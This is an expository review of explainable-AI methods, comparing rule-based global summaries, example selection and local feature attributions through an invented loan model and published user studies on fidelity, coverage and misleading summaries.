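# Global Model Summaries and Local Explanations: Which Helps People Predict What an AI Will Do?

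## Mental models and the two kinds of explanation meant to build them

A mental model of an AI system is a person's working beliefs about how the system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, have two main ways of improving those beliefs. A global summary describes a model's behavior as a whole or across a stated region of its inputs. A local explanation accounts for why the model gave one particular output. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) distinguish between asking how a model works and why it arrived at this result. Both kinds of explanation matter most for a black box, a model whose workings users cannot read directly because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret.

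*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) contrasts mental models, which form quickly and stay incomplete, with conceptual models, the accurate accounts that experts build slowly and deliberately. The team found that knowing the technology is not enough to correct a mental model. Their example was WordBot, a neural network that gives one-word hints in a guessing game. Someone who knew only the system's components would have expected better hints for "paris" than "city", "usa" and "plant", because WordBot could draw on stored facts that included the Eiffel Tower and Paris's place as the capital of France.

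Users need a mental model of an AI system to predict its outputs, know where it makes errors and decide when to rely on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a model's decision boundary, which divides inputs by the output they receive, from its error boundary, which divides them by whether that output is correct. A doctor who misjudges a diagnostic system's error boundary may accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one.

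Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn an AI's error boundary from experience alone. Online workers judged objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer themselves paid nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Workers improved slowly with practice. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first decided that it failed only on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to find the real pattern. When Marvin also made errors outside the pattern, the share of workers choosing well stayed near half.

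*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports that 72% of people who had worked with an AI assistant for sorting videos of blood vessels either disagreed that they knew what types of errors it made or were unsure. Knowing this can help a great deal. In a combat game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers rigged the AI to stop fighting in certain situations, for instance when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI.

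### One loan model, described five ways

An invented example makes the options concrete. A lender uses a black box to approve or decline personal loans. It has four inputs: yearly income, debt as a share of income, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, and years in the current job. Inside are several hundred decision trees, and an applicant's score is the percentage of trees that vote to approve. The lender runs the model on 1,000 old loans, all of which it granted before it had the model, so it knows who repaid. The model approves 615 of them:

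| Applicants | Approved, no missed payment | Approved, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt under 30%, income $60,000 or more | 295 of 300 | 30 of 50 |
| Debt under 30%, income under $60,000 | 170 of 200 | 5 of 50 |
| Debt 30% or more, income $60,000 or more | 90 of 120 | 5 of 40 |
| Debt 30% or more, income under $60,000 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 60 |

Users normally see a shorter description instead of such a table, which nobody could draw for forty inputs. Suppose a new applicant, Ines, earns $80,000, has debts of 20% of her income, missed one payment and started her job six months ago. A loan officer wants to know what the model will do with her application.

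One possible description is a rule list, a series of if-then rules that the reader takes in order, each applying only if all earlier ones failed:

1. If the applicant missed a payment, decline.
2. Otherwise, if debt is under 30% of income, approve.
3. Otherwise, if income is $60,000 or more, approve.
4. Otherwise, decline.

The officer finds the answer, decline, on the top line. The list is convenient because it gives an answer for every possible applicant, but it is harder to read than it looks. "Income of $60,000 or more, approve" applies only to people with heavy debts and no missed payment, because the lines above it have already covered everyone else. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, object to rule lists for this reason. The list also doesn't show where the model departs from it, as it does in Ines's case. The model approved 30 of the 50 past applicants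 in her position.

Lakkaraju and colleagues prefer a decision set, whose rules have no order, so that a reader can take each one alone:

- If there is no missed payment and debt is under 30%, approve.
- If there is a missed payment and debt is 30% or more, decline.
- If debt is 30% or more and income is under $60,000, decline.

None of these rules applies to Ines. A decision set therefore needs a default output for cases that no rule fits, and a way to break ties when rules with different outputs fit the same case. In the data that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, 14% to 22% of cases needed one or the other. If the default here is the model's most common output, the officer would predict that the model approves Ines, which is the opposite of the forecast from the rule list, even though both sets of rules describe the same model.

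The lender could instead show three selected cases. The model approved someone with an income of $90,000, debts of 15%, no missed payments and six years in the job. It declined someone with $40,000, debts of 45%, no missed payments and three years in the job. It approved someone with $75,000, debts of 25%, a missed payment and four years in the job. The third applicant is much like Ines, and most readers would guess that she would be approved too. But she has been in her job for only six months, and the cases don't show whether that matters, so readers have to decide for themselves what counts as similar.

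*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior description" for details of how a model performs on subgroups of cases. For the loan model, a description might read: "The model is right for 85% of applicants overall, but for only 60% of those with less than a year in their current job. Most of its mistakes in that group are refusals of people who would have repaid." Unlike the other descriptions, this gives the officer a reason to double-check the output if the model refuses Ines, but it doesn't forecast whether the model will refuse her.

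All four are global summaries. The fifth description is local and concerns another applicant, Karl. He earns $42,000, has debts of 20%, missed a payment and has been in his job for three years. His score is 10, and the average is 62. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on that one output: missed payment −48, income −20, time in the job −1, low debt +17. These add up to −52, the gap between Karl's score and the average. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied attributions of this type, called Shapley values, and point out that they condense a model's complexity, including the way features interact, into a few accessible numbers.

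The explanation makes it clear enough that the missed payment led to Karl's rejection, but it is harder to apply to Ines because the 48 points are specific to Karl's combination of features. Among people with low debts, a missed payment cuts the approval rate from 85% to 10% for those with incomes under $60,000, and from 98% to 60% for those with higher incomes. An officer could discover this difference by comparing many attributions, and *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) notes that local explanations leave users to infer the broader pattern from individual examples.

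### Fidelity and coverage

The rule list and the decision set are both surrogate models, which are simple, readable models that imitate a black box. Researchers train them on the black box's outputs, whether those outputs are right or wrong. For example, in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) built rule-based surrogates for a neural network that labeled people as depressed or healthy from their medical histories.

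Fidelity is the share of cases in which a summary gives the same output as the model it describes. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it for a surrogate *h*, a black box *t* and a set of examples *E*:

fidelity = (number of examples in *E* on which *h* and *t* agree) ÷ (number of examples in *E*)

The rule list agrees with the loan model on 160 of the 200 applicants with a missed payment, 465 of the 500 the list approves for low debt, 90 of the 120 it approves for income, and 160 of the remaining 180. That is 875 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%. Fidelity measures how often a surrogate matches the model's predictions, not whether those predictions are correct, so a surrogate that copied all of them, including the mistakes, would have perfect fidelity.

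Coverage is the share of cases to which a summary or explanation applies. The rule list has a coverage of 100% because its final "otherwise" applies to every remaining case. The three rules of the decision set apply to 780 applicants, a coverage of 78%, and agree with the model on 720 of those, or 92%. If the other 220 default to "approve", which matches the model's decision for 125 of them, agreement over all 1,000 applicants is 84.5%. The lender could truthfully advertise either 92% or 84.5%, so a reader needs to know the coverage to interpret the number.

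A fidelity score is also an average over particular cases. The rule list matches the model for 87.5% of applicants overall, but for only 20 of the 50 in Ines's position, or 40%. The score can also drop when the applicants change. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) compares the fidelity of several methods on their training data and on data from a shifted population. The fidelity of MUSE, a rule-based method that relies entirely on the training data, dropped the most, by 21% to 23%.

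### From one case to every case

There is no sharp line between global and local explanations. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple models that approximate the black box well on some region of inputs. A global explanation covers all the inputs on which people are meant to use the model, while a local one covers everything within a distance *r* of one chosen case, so a local explanation becomes global if *r* is large enough. In the loan example, Karl's attribution covers one applicant, the rule "missed payment and debt of 30% or more, decline" covers 100, and the rule list covers all 1,000. Lakkaraju and Caruana work in the middle of this range, with rules that apply only within an outer condition such as "patients over 50". *GLARE* (2026) combines local explanations into one global structure of logical rules, which users can then ask questions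 about in ordinary language.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) make the connection exact by measuring how far a small set of chosen features, *K*, determines the model's output. For a given applicant *x*, the local relevance of *K* is the probability that the model gives the same output to a random applicant *z* who matches *x* on *K*. The global relevance is the average of that probability over all applicants *x*. The model declined Karl, and it declined 160 of the 200 people with a missed payment, so when *K* contains only the missed payment, the local relevance for him is 80%. For each of the 40 people it approved despite a missed payment, the local relevance is 20%. The global relevance across all 1,000 applicants is about 61%, so a feature can explain one decision well and the model as a whole rather badly. Adding the income and debt bands to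 *K* raises the global relevance to about 82%.

### Four things that studies measure

Experiments on explanations test different things, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, group the measures into families that include users' mental models, satisfaction, trust and reliance, and task performance. Comparing global summaries with local explanations requires distinguishing four outcomes.

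To test whether someone reads an explanation correctly, a researcher can give them the rule list and ask which output it gives for Ines. The right answer is "decline". Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a test of this type, with multiple-choice questions about the boundaries between classes. Their rules were the model itself, so anyone who read them correctly also predicted the model correctly. A surrogate only approximates the model, so someone can read it correctly and still predict the model's output incorrectly.

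In a simulation test, people predict the black box's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who applies the rule list perfectly will score about 87.5% on applicants like the 1,000, and much worse on people like Ines. Scores depend heavily on the test's design, especially on whether the explanation reveals the answer.

**Relying on the model appropriately** means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An officer may predict every refusal and still not know which ones are mistakes. Bansal and colleagues likewise note that some explanations describe how a system works without disclosing when it will fail. Conversely, an officer who knows only the behavior description may override the model at the right moments without being able to predict its outputs.

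Researchers use ratings, which are easy to collect, to measure whether people feel they understand a model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about a model with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 and trust by 0.26. Such ratings may not show whether people can predict the model any better. Chromik and colleagues gave Shapley attributions for loan decisions to 40 participants in a moderated study and 107 in an online one, and found that people's sense of understanding fell once they had to apply it. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants rated a transparent algorithm as easier to understand than Shapley explanations, but scored higher on the understanding test with the Shapley explanations.

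Researchers also disagree about what to give users. Some favor rules, arguing that a short set of if-then statements lets people work out the output for cases they have never seen. Others favor examples, arguing that people learn how a system acts from a few well-chosen cases. Supporters of behavior descriptions would tell users in plain words which cases the model gets right and which it gets wrong, because users need to know this to decide whether to follow it. Supporters of local explanations reply that users mostly want to understand the decision in front of them, often because it has just surprised them.

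## The case for describing the whole model in rules

Supporters of rules argue that they help people predict what a model will do in new cases. A loan officer who knows that the model declines people with a missed payment and heavy debts can often tell at once what it will do with the next applicant, while one who has read explanations for a hundred past decisions still has to guess. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore call a model interpretable only if a person can see its decision boundaries by looking at the rules, not just understand how it reached one particular output.

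They add that people often have to decide with partial information. A doctor with half of a patient's history wants to know whether that half already settles the diagnosis and, if not, what to find out next. Rules help with both questions because they list the conditions that still need checking. A local explanation can't help yet, because the model has no output to explain until someone fills in the remaining inputs.

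Rules can also reveal patterns that hold only within one group of cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built a surrogate for a black box that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. The surrogate was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which every path works as a rule. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those who also had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for the rest. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, and suggested it was more likely that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have started them on preventive care. If so, a hospital that followed the model could end the care that was keeping their risk down. None of these diagnoses ranked among the black box's 40 most influential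 features overall, so a simple ranking of features would have missed the pattern.

### Why the order of rules matters

People who favor rules disagree about how to arrange them. Lakkaraju and colleagues learned a rule list and a decision set from the same medical records, which covered about 150,000 patients with six different diseases. The rule list begins:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older, predict lung cancer.
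2. Otherwise, if the patient is at risk of depression, predict depression.
3. Otherwise, if the patient's body mass index is at least 0.2 (on the dataset's own scale) and the patient is 60 or older, predict diabetes.

The third rule shows only two conditions, weight and age, but a reader has to check six because the rule applies only when the first two don't. In full, it predicts diabetes if the patient has a body mass index of at least 0.2, is 60 or older, is not at risk of depression, and does not have the combination of respiratory illness, smoking and an age of 50 or more. The sixth rule shows a single condition, tiredness, but a reader has to keep track of ten to apply it properly.

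The list also spreads single diseases across several rules. Depression appears in the second, fourth and sixth rules, each with more unstated exclusions than the last, so readers have to combine all three to work out which patients the model labels as depressed. Diseases that come late in a list are described least clearly, because the list defines them only as what remains after the others. In one comparison on these records, a list of 11 rules had no rule for two rare blood cancers.

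One of the decision set's seven rules is "If the patient smokes, has a body mass index of at least 0.2 and is 60 or older, predict diabetes." No rule above it changes its meaning. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes such sets as easy to use because readers can scan for the rule that applies and read the output next to it.

A reader can predict the output from one matching rule only if no other matching rule gives a different output. In the example set, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index of 0.3 fits both the diabetes rule and another that predicts lung cancer. A tie-breaking procedure outside the rules then decides the output, so a reader who stops at the first match may feel certain and be wrong.

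Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found such conflicts throughout the output of two rule-learning programs, Orange and Boomer. They took every pair of rules with different outputs and checked whether one case could satisfy both. About 50% of the pairs conflicted in Orange's rule sets, and 99% did in Boomer's. These figures overstate the trouble a user would meet, because they count any case that is logically possible, even if no such person exists. Boomer also uses overlapping rules on purpose, because combining many of them makes it more accurate. Still, calling something a decision set doesn't guarantee that people can read its rules one at a time.

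Siala and colleagues don't recommend going back to rule lists either. They point to earlier work on finding a smallest group of facts that guarantees a list's output. This task is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case, and people can't be expected to do it in their heads. Decision trees avoid conflicts because each case follows exactly one path, but the trees the team examined often included conditions that made no difference to the output.

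### How the algorithm builds a decision set

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their algorithm to keep overlap low. It first runs Apriori, a standard method for finding frequent patterns in data. Apriori lists every combination of conditions, such as "smokes and is 60 or older", that holds for at least 1% of the cases. The algorithm then pairs each combination with each possible output to make candidate rules. Most of these are bad, so it next searches for a group of good ones.

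To compare groups, the algorithm gives any set of rules *R* a score with seven parts, each with its own weight λ:

score(*R*) = λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + λ₂*f*₂(*R*) + … + λ₇*f*₇(*R*)

| Part | Aim | What lowers or raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | Few rules | Each extra rule lowers it |
| *f*₂ | Short rules | Each extra condition lowers it |
| *f*₃ | Little repetition | Each case that fits two rules with the same output lowers it |
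| *f*₄ | Little conflict | Each case that fits two rules with different outputs lowers it |
| *f*₅ | Class coverage | Each output that has at least one rule raises it |
| *f*₆ | Precision | Each case that fits a rule but has a different true label lowers it |
| *f*₇ | Recall | Each case that at least one rule labels correctly raises it |

The weights matter because the aims conflict. The team chose the weights by trying different values on 5% of the data. They kept the most accurate result that had at most 15 rules, left no more than 15% of cases uncovered and included a rule for every output. When they removed the aim of covering every output, the set lost its rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

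The last step is to search for a set of rules that scores well. A thousand candidate rules can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, far too many to check, so the algorithm uses smooth local search. It starts with no rules and estimates how much each candidate would change the score if added to a random sample weighted toward the rules chosen so far. It adds a candidate that would raise the score enough, drops one that would lower it, and repeats until no such change is left. The method relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that a rule contributes less to a large set than to a small one.

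Because of this property, running the algorithm twice with different settings and keeping the better result guarantees an expected score of at least about two fifths of the best possible. This is weaker than it sounds, because five of the seven parts of the score are highest when there are no rules, so with some choices of weights an empty set would also meet the guarantee.

The results on real data are better evidence. For the medical records, the algorithm produced a decision set of 12 rules, which averaged 3.2 conditions each and included at least one rule for each disease. The competing rule list had 11 rules, but they averaged 8.5 conditions each, counting those carried over from earlier rules. The decision set was slightly less accurate than the best black-box models.

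### Testing the two formats on students

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people could read the rules by recruiting 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a rule list for the medical data and answered ten true-or-false questions. In a typical question, students judged whether they could be absolutely sure that a patient who smokes and has a respiratory illness has lung cancer. With the decision set above, the answer is no, because the rule also requires the patient to be at least 50. Students then wrote two descriptions of the patients the model assigns to a given disease. Two evaluators marked each description, and the team excluded those on which the evaluators disagreed.

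| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The students' mistakes help explain the gap. Students with either format sometimes described one rule for a disease and forgot the others. Those with the rule list also left out the exclusions carried over from earlier rules. Whichever format they had, students mostly described a collection of unconnected conditions, which is correct for a decision set but not for a rule list.

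The comparison tests more than format, though, because different algorithms produced the set and the list, so the two contained different rules. A complete description of a disease from a rule list also has to mention more conditions, which gives students more chances to make mistakes and accounts for some of the extra words. Because nobody saw both formats, differences between the two groups of students may also have contributed, although a gap of 81% to 17% is too large for that to be the main explanation.

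A separate study by Bastani and colleagues suggests that the difficulty does come from the order of the rules. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two summaries of the diabetes model, a rule list and a much larger decision tree. One question required students to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the equivalent question about the tree, even though all of them could program and the list looked like ordinary code. For another model, which balanced a pole on a moving cart, the team compared a tree with a decision set and found no significant difference.

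### Using rules to describe a black box

The decision sets in the Stanford study were complete models, but rules can also act as a surrogate for an existing black box. Lakkaraju and Caruana, working with Ece Kamar and Jure Leskovec, called their method for this BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations). It arranges its rules on two levels, with outer conditions that pick out a group of people and inner rules for how the black box treats them. Part of BETA's summary of a neural network for diagnosing depression reads:

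- For men under 50:
  - If there is past depression but no insomnia or melancholy, predict healthy.
  - If there is past depression with insomnia, melancholy and tiredness, predict depression.
- For women of 50 or older:
  - If there is a family history of depression, with melancholy and tiredness but no insomnia, predict depression.
  - If there is no family history, insomnia, melancholy or tiredness, predict healthy.

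Another set of rules covers people outside these groups. BETA chooses rules much as the earlier algorithm does, but it rewards agreement with the black box and discourages using the same feature on both levels. Its summary matched the network for about 85% of people when the rules averaged ten conditions each, and less often when they were shorter.

In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed the method further as MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). Like BETA, MUSE lets users choose the features that define the outer groups. A fixed summary might not mention smoking or exercise, but a doctor who wants to know how the network treats smokers who don't exercise can select those two features, and MUSE will build a summary around them.

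The team tested three rule formats on 33 people, each of whom saw one summary of the depression network and answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labeled "healthy" and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. People answered 94.5% of questions correctly with MUSE, 89.2% with an ordinary decision set and 83.7% with a rule list. Average times were 160, 231 and 369 seconds, respectively.

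Another 11 people answered the same questions with a summary customized to each question, so a question about smoking and exercise came with a summary organized by those two features. They got 98.3% right and took only 78 seconds. But the researchers picked the features. In practice, a doctor would have to know which features to ask about, and the study didn't test that.

The differences in accuracy are also small. If the 33 people were split evenly, each format received 55 answers, and the gap between MUSE and the ordinary decision set is about three answers. Customization added about two more. The time savings are more convincing. The BETA paper reports the same figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

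A last group of 12 people compared MUSE with LIME, a well-known method for explaining individual outputs, and all 12 preferred MUSE for answering questions like these. The researchers had planned a scored test, but early discussions with a few people suggested that the questions were almost impossible to answer with LIME, because it doesn't specify which cases each explanation covers. This is fair evidence in favor of rules, but it is narrow, because every question was about the model's behavior across a group, which is what MUSE describes, and participants never had to work out why the network had labeled a particular patient as depressed.

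### Reading the rules or predicting the model?

Critics can object that these studies tested reading comprehension. Participants had the rules in front of them, and the MUSE team marked answers correct if they matched the rules, regardless of what the neural network would have done. Suppose a summary matches a model's output in 85% of cases and a reader applies the summary correctly 94.5% of the time. If there are two possible outputs and the reader's errors are unrelated to the summary's, the reader will predict the model's output correctly about 81% of the time.

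The studies also had no group that predicted the model's outputs without seeing any rules. If a network labels 80% of people as healthy, someone who always guesses "healthy" will do almost as well as a careful reader. The results can therefore show that one format is easier to read than another, but not how much any format improves people's predictions. And since participants never had to answer without the rules in front of them, the studies show little about what understanding of the model they would retain when they saw the next patient.

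The objection about fidelity doesn't apply to the 47 students, because their rules were the whole model. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the answers implied by their summaries were true of the black box. For diabetes, all four answers they could check held for the decision tree, and three of the four held for the rule list. For the cart, every answer held for both formats. This is encouraging, but there were only a handful of questions, and they were about groups, such as whether the model usually rates patients over 41 as high risk. A summary could answer such questions correctly and still be wrong about many members of the group.

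People don't always need to remember the rules. A lender could display them next to each application, which would put the loan officer in much the same position as the participants. This supports using the rules as a reference, but it doesn't show that reading them gives people a lasting, accurate sense of the model.

### Summaries that hide what a model relies on

A more troubling objection is that a summary can match almost every output and still be wrong about the reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with 47 law students who all knew something about how judges decide on bail. The students first chose which of 37 facts about defendants a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

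The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They built it from readable rules so that some students could inspect it directly. They also adapted MUSE to produce three summaries of the model, controlling which features each summary could mention. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one summary and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

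| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the pattern is stark. The students' written reasons confirm that race and gender mattered most to them, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the summaries showed correlations, not causes.

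This is possible because other features can stand in for the forbidden ones, as a postal code can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the summary has perfect fidelity. In their example, two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal. The black box outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the summary outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0, so they always agree despite using different inputs.

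The third summary would correctly predict the model's output for about 98% of similar defendants. But it would be useless for predicting how the model would treat the same defendant if their race were different, since according to the summary race plays no part. It could also fail without warning if the model were used somewhere the features were correlated differently.

The researchers suggest letting people explore the model interactively. Six students who weren't in the main comparison used MUSE this way and could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of them trusted the model. This is promising, but six people is a tiny sample. Exploration also works only if users think of the right question and the model's seller hasn't blocked the answer. The study shows that someone can deliberately mislead people with a summary, but it doesn't establish how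 often ordinary summaries mislead people by accident.

### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that a completely faithful summary would make the black box unnecessary, and that users can't tell when a less faithful one is wrong. In Rudin's view, a summary that disagrees with the black box 10% of the time is reason enough to distrust both the summary and the black box. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

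Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple surrogate for COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. The law students had the opposite problem, because their summaries hid a model's use of race. In both cases, readers couldn't tell from the summary whether the model itself used race.

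The alternative that Rudin offers for COMPAS is short enough to memorize. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
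4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a rule list, the format that gave the Stanford students so much trouble, but it has only three rules, so there is little to keep track of. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin calculates that if staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Anyone who reads the rule list correctly will predict its output every time. They won't necessarily know when that output is mistaken, but they can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and take that into account themselves.

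The argument depends on whether readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Bastani and colleagues think using a readable model often means giving up accuracy, and Lakkaraju and Bastani say complex models typically perform better. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for data in which each column means something to a person. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing them improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

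Rudin admits that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a model simple enough for customers to copy. One proposal would ban black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task. Either rule could change how courts and lenders choose their tools, but would do little for people who use large language models, which have no readable equivalent of similar ability, or for a loan officer whose employer has already bought a black box.

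## The case for showing a few well-chosen examples of behavior

Rules work best when a model's inputs are things people can name, such as income or age. A self-driving car responds to changing traffic, and a list of rules for its behavior would be too long to read or too vague to apply. The same is true of models that play games or recognize dog breeds. Supporters of examples would instead show people what the model does in a few cases and rely on them to infer what it does in others.

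Showing examples has some support from psychology. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, draw on exemplar theory, which holds that people classify a new object by comparing it with similar ones they remember. Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that sports scouts already judge players from videos of key moments, and that watching everything isn't practical. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and viewers may give up before anything important happens, so someone has to choose which cases to show.

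### Covering the features that matter

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, introduced LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a single output. The paper also describes submodular pick, a way of choosing which explained cases to show someone who has time for only a few. It looks for cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible.

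Suppose LIME explains five decisions by the loan model and names the two strongest features in each:

| Applicant | Missed payment | Income | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Importance** | √4 = 2.0 | √3 = 1.7 | √2 = 1.4 | √1 = 1.0 |

A feature's importance, *I*ⱼ, is the square root of its column total. In practice the table would hold the size of each feature's influence instead of ones and zeros. The coverage of a set of cases *V* is then:

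coverage(*V*) = sum of *I*ⱼ over every feature *j* that appears in at least one case in *V*

The algorithm starts with the case that has the highest coverage. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 tie at 2.0 + 1.7 = 3.7, so it picks one, say Applicant 1. Applicants 2 and 3 would now add nothing, because the reader has already seen both their features. Applicant 4 would add 1.4 for debt, and Applicant 5 would add 2.4 for debt and time in the job. The algorithm picks Applicant 5, which brings the coverage to 6.1, the highest possible. Ranking the applicants by their separate scores would have put Applicant 5 last and shown the reader two identical explanations.

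Finding the best set is NP-hard, but because coverage has diminishing returns, this step-by-step method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. However, it covers only individual features, not their combinations, so a reader could see every feature in the table without discovering that a missed payment hurts low-income applicants most.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on online workers who weren't experts in machine learning. The workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from clues that would be useless elsewhere, such as the names of people who posted often. It scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained on cleaned-up data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers saw explanations of six documents, with six words highlighted in each, and said which classifier would do better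 in the real world. The 100 workers in each condition did well, but they did clearly better when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were chosen at random.

In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Each worker saw ten documents with explanations. The researchers then retrained the classifier and gave it to new workers, for three rounds in all. Choosing documents by submodular pick led to better classifiers than choosing them at random, and workers deleted about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. The three rounds took less than 11 minutes of work per classifier.

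Both experiments show that the choice of cases matters when people check a model for bad clues. But nobody had to predict an output, and every case came with an explanation, so it isn't clear how much the workers would have learned from the cases alone.

### Typical cases and their exceptions

People who see only typical cases may assume that the rest are similar. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) therefore pair typical cases, called prototypes, with "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. In their slides, they note that firefighters and others who face complex decisions reason from past cases, but that people tend to over-generalize.

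Their algorithm, MMD-critic, needs a way to score how similar any two cases are. It first looks for a set of prototypes that resemble the data as a whole without resembling each other too much:

score = 2 × (average similarity between the data and the prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

To find criticisms, it then calculates a gap for each remaining case *x*:

gap(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to all the data) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes)

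A large positive gap means cases like *x* are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and a large negative gap means they are less common. MMD-critic picks cases with large gaps in either direction and favors ones that differ from each other. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes and dogs in motion.

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of them. Each participant worked with four kinds of material:

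| Material shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A few random photographs | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the photographs | 56% | 1.86 |

Seeing all the photographs took the longest and helped no more than seeing a few random ones. But the study had only four participants, too few to tell whether criticisms add anything to prototypes. Jitkrittum (2017) raised the small sample as a weakness when presenting the paper to a journal club.

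The participants were also learning about a collection of photographs rather than a model. MMD-critic picks unusual inputs, but a model may handle an unusual input in an ordinary way. For the loan model, a useful exception would be an applicant it approved despite a missed payment, even if that applicant's details were common. Kim and colleagues suggest adapting the similarity score to a particular model, but leave this for future work.

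### Scenes where an agent's choice matters most

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as a program that plays a game. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try different actions and receive rewards for good results. The rule an agent follows after learning is its policy, and a policy summary is a short set of scenes that show how the agent acts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists policy summaries among four main ways to explain an agent's overall behavior.

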